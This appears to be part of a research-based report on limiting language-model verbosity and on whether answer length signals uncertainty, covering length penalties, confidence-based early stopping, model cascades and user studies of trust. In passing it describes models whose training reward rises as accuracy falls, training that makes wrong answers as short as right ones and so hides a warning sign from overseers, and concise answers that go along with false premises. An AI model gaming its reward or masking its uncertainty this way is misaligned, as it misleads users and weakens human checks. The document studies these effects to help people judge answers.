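The crudest limit is a cap on the number of tokens. A cap doesn't make the model more certain of its answer, and it can cut off useful work. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Compression Regularization* that two Qwen3 models kept solving more of the hard mathematics problems as the cap rose. But developers can at least see which answers hit the cap and treat that as a sign of trouble.

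Another option is to ask for a short answer. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), this instruction cut large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 (60%), but shortened small models' responses by only 15%. Brevity can also reduce accuracy. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, found that most models tended to give false information when told to be concise. Language models, which can favour long answers, did the grading, so the researchers reread 100 of the answers. They found three grading mistakes among the 50 concise answers and three among the other 50, so a large bias is unlikely. Concise answers may be less accurate because correcting a false premise takes more words than going along with it.

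Developers can also penalise length during training. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the reward for an answer of $\ell$ tokens:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-\gamma\ell & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\gamma$ is small so that correctness still matters most. If the penalty is too large, the model's reward can rise even as its accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and subtracted 0.005 points per token from every answer, right or wrong. The model's average response on GSM8K fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By this formula, its average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

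Wang and colleagues compared gentler methods on Qwen3-4B. Their own method doesn't penalise length. It gives extra weight to the shortest right answer in each group of attempts at a question. These are the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 8,809 | 68.4% |
| **GRPO** | 5,689 | 69.5% |
| **GRPO, favouring the shortest right answer** | 4,716 | 71.3% |
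| **GRPO, penalty relative to a fixed length** | 4,712 | 66.3% |
| **GRPO, penalty relative to the group's lengths** | 2,993 | 60.3% |

The third and fourth rows are almost equal in length but differ by five points in accuracy, so how a developer shortens the text matters as well as how much.

### Whether shorter text hides the warning

Training a model to write less could leave it just as uncertain while removing length as a warning sign. If wrong answers become as short as right ones, developers can no longer use length to find them. This is more an argument than an established result. A direct test would measure the model's confidence, and how well length predicts its errors, before and after the training. Three findings support the argument indirectly.

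In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models to prefer the shorter of two responses, whether or not it was right. Responses became 30% to 60% shorter, and accuracy stayed roughly the same. Most of the reduction came from wrong responses, while right ones shrank by 10% to 25%. The gap in length between right and wrong responses therefore narrowed, even though the models made about as many mistakes. These are averages, so length could still rank answers well by how likely they are to be right. Wrong responses also shrank much less on MATH, the harder of the two benchmarks, than on GSM8K.

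In experiments by Wang and colleagues, shorter attempts at a question were at first more likely to be right, but this correlation moved towards zero as training continued under both length penalties. They measured the correlation among attempts at the same question, but a warning based on length mostly has to compare answers to different questions.

The simplest demonstration involves no training. Zhang and colleagues took Llama 3 8B's verbose replies to questions about research papers and kept only the first four tokens of each. This removed nearly all the padding but left the replies about as inaccurate as before, with average recall falling only from 44.93% to 43.13%.

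Some training methods might preserve more of the warning. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that rewarding brevity only in right answers produced shorter text and higher accuracy than rewarding it in all answers. That reward gives the model no direct reason to shorten its wrong answers, but they may get shorter anyway because the model can't be certain which ones are wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a reward for well-calibrated confidence. This improved calibration even on kinds of task that weren't in the training, where ordinary training for right answers made it worse.

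### Stopping once stated confidence is high

A system can also use the model's own confidence to decide when to stop. *Think Just Enough* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested a way to do this without further training. Whenever the model writes "Wait" or the marker that ends its reasoning trace, the software pauses it and has it rate its confidence with one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". If it chooses "almost certain" (90% or more), the software ends the trace and the model gives its answer. If the model writes the end marker but chooses a lower rating, the software replaces the marker with "Wait".

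The researchers tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions:

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, early stopping | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **QwQ** | 9,260 | 7,512 | 76.75% | 79.17% |
| **Qwen3** | 8,148 | 6,624 | 80.32% | 81.25% |
| **R1-Distill** | 7,057 | 5,387 | 66.75% | 67.37% |

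Early stopping saved 19% to 24% of the tokens without reducing average accuracy. The small gains in accuracy may be noise. Most of QwQ's gain came from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so three more right answers raise the score by 10 points.

The confidence threshold has to be high. On the same AIME problems, letting QwQ stop at "highly likely" (80% to 90%) saved only another 3% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 76.67% to 70%. The method also worked badly on an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote less but lost much more accuracy than the reasoning models did.

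Early stopping might make length a better warning, because it shortens the traces of confident answers and lets the others continue. This is a prediction, not a result from the paper. The warning would fail when the model is confidently wrong, since those traces would also be short.

A system that keeps reasoning until the model's confidence is high also needs a way to stop if confidence stays low. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA's factual questions rose by over 15% as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. If the model hasn't learned a fact, more reasoning may only make it more likely to guess. A developer could set a limit on reasoning, after which the system returns "I don't know".

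### Passing verbose answers to a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues use verbosity to decide which model should answer. Their cascade arranges models from weakest to strongest and follows these steps:

1. Ask the weakest model for a concise answer.
2. If the reply has three tokens or fewer, return it.
3. If it is longer, discard it and ask the next model.
4. If every model gives a verbose reply, return the last one.

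With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, the share of verbose replies on Qasper, a dataset of questions about research papers, fell from 63.81% to 16.60%. The second figure appears as 16.16% in the paper's abstract, but that is the average over all five datasets.

Much of this fall occurs because the final reply is verbose only if both models are verbose. GPT-4o on its own was verbose on 31.79% of the Qasper questions. If the two models were verbose independently of each other, both would be verbose on 0.6381 × 0.3179, or about 20%, of the questions. The cascade's 16.60% is fairly close to that, so it doesn't show that either model became less uncertain.

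For all three pairs of models tested, sending the stronger model the questions that drew verbose replies gave better accuracy, on the paper's measure, than sending it randomly chosen questions at the same cost. Gemma 2 9B followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better than either model alone. For Mistral and GPT-4o, verbosity was a better guide than perplexity to which replies to replace.

But the measure, the F1 score, favours short replies. It combines recall with precision, the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference answer:

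$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

If the reference answer is one word, a three-word reply that contains it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, so it scores 0.5, while the word alone scores 1. Some of the improvement could therefore come from less padding rather than from more questions answered correctly.

The savings depend on how often the first model is verbose. At the paper's prices, GPT-4o cost about 29 times as much as Mistral to read the same text, and reading the source is most of the cost here. Since 64% of the Qasper questions go on to GPT-4o, the cascade costs roughly two thirds as much as using GPT-4o for every question.

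The cascade does not check concise replies. Mistral's concise replies on Qasper had an average recall of only 66%, so many were wrong or incomplete. The three-token limit also works only when the right answer is known to be very short. A developer whose users want full explanations would need another way to recognise padding.

### Showing sources and exposing contradictions

A developer can change what appears beside an answer without changing the answer itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta.

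Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

| What participants saw | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
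| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **Sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **Explanation and sources** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only an answer, people agreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. The standard error of each difference is roughly 3 to 4 points, so the 5-point increase, taken alone, could be due to chance. But when sources were present, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by almost 9 points. Adding sources to an answer with no explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

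Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. Participants wrote one for 65.3% of the bare wrong answers, but for only 27.6% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation and no sources.

The best display depends on how often the model is right. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions that people answer correctly is $0.799a+0.231(1-a)$ with an explanation and sources, and $0.734a+0.318(1-a)$ with sources alone. People do better with the explanation when $a$ is above about 57%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they would answer 74.2% of questions correctly with the explanation and 69.2% without it. Leaving out the explanation would prevent some mistakes, but it would also lead people to reject more right answers. These figures assume that people would trust a better model's answers at the same rates as they trusted Theta's.

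Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every system's sources.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest having software find and highlight such contradictions. Palod and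 colleagues tested showing arguments for and against an answer, which would be a more deliberate way to expose conflicts.

### Certainty cues and reasoning behind a button

The wording of an explanation can influence people as much as a mistake in its reasoning does. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a step-by-step rationale that was either sound or flawed. The rationale ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither.

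| Condition | Accepted the answer | Trust in the answer (1 to 5) | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain cue** | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| **No cue** | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| **Uncertain cue** | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| **Sound rationale** | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| **Flawed rationale** | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

Switching the cue from doubt to certainty raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, while correcting the rationale raised it by 8. Trust differed between the two cues by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

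The flaws affected only the rationale. In the Miami example, the flawed version placed the city in California but still concluded, correctly, that it isn't on the West Coast. The answers came from a fact-checking dataset and were presumably right, so people who rejected them because of a doubtful sentence made a worse decision. A certainty cue can help only if it reflects the model's actual confidence, as in the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues simulated.

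Sun and colleagues also varied when people saw the rationale. Acceptance was 89% when it appeared at once, 95% when it appeared after a delay that depended on its length, and 88% when people had to press a button to see it. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. It gives developers no reason to expect that putting a long rationale behind a button will make people more sceptical, though a button may still save them time.

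### Deciding which answers to check

A user who can't check everything should check an answer when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of checking. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $E$ the cost of an error and $C$ the cost of a check, the rule is to check when

$$pE>C.$$

Suppose an error costs $20 and a check costs $2 (the calculation is the same for minutes). Checking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 10%. In the earlier example of a warning based on length, 25% of the flagged answers were wrong and 5.3% of the others. The expected cost of not checking is 0.25 × $20 = $5 for a flagged answer and about $1.06 for an unflagged one, so only the flagged answers are worth checking.

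That example had 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If every check finds and corrects the error, the total costs are:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check nothing** | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Check everything** | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| **Check flagged answers** | 480 | 800 | 1,280 |

Training against length could lose the 720 that the warning saves. If the training made right and wrong answers equally long and left the 100 errors in place, the cost would return to 2,000. The training would have to reduce the errors to 64 to make up for the lost warning.

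Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share $d$ of them, the rule becomes $pdE>C$. In the experiment with Theta, people who clicked on a source after a wrong answer gave the right answer 37% of the time. If clicking on a source catches 37% of errors, checking a flagged answer saves only 0.25 × 0.37 × 20 = 1.85 on average. That is less than $C = 2$, so even the flagged answers wouldn't be worth checking this way.

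The rule also requires error rates from the user's own task. The 25% and 5.3% are invented, and a benchmark's figures may not carry over, since Althoubi found that length predicts errors better for some answer formats than for others. Althoubi concludes that researchers should judge confidence signals by the decisions they lead to rather than by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

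To measure the rates, a user can grade a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones. If 25 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%, above the 10% threshold. If 5 of 100 unflagged answers are wrong, it runs from about 2% to 11%, so the user can't yet be sure that skipping them is right. With 21 wrong out of 400, the interval narrows to between 3.5% and 8%, which is below the threshold, so the user can skip unflagged answers. The threshold falls when errors cost more. If an error costs 1,000 and a check still costs 2, the user should check any answer with more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong, which in this example means all of them.
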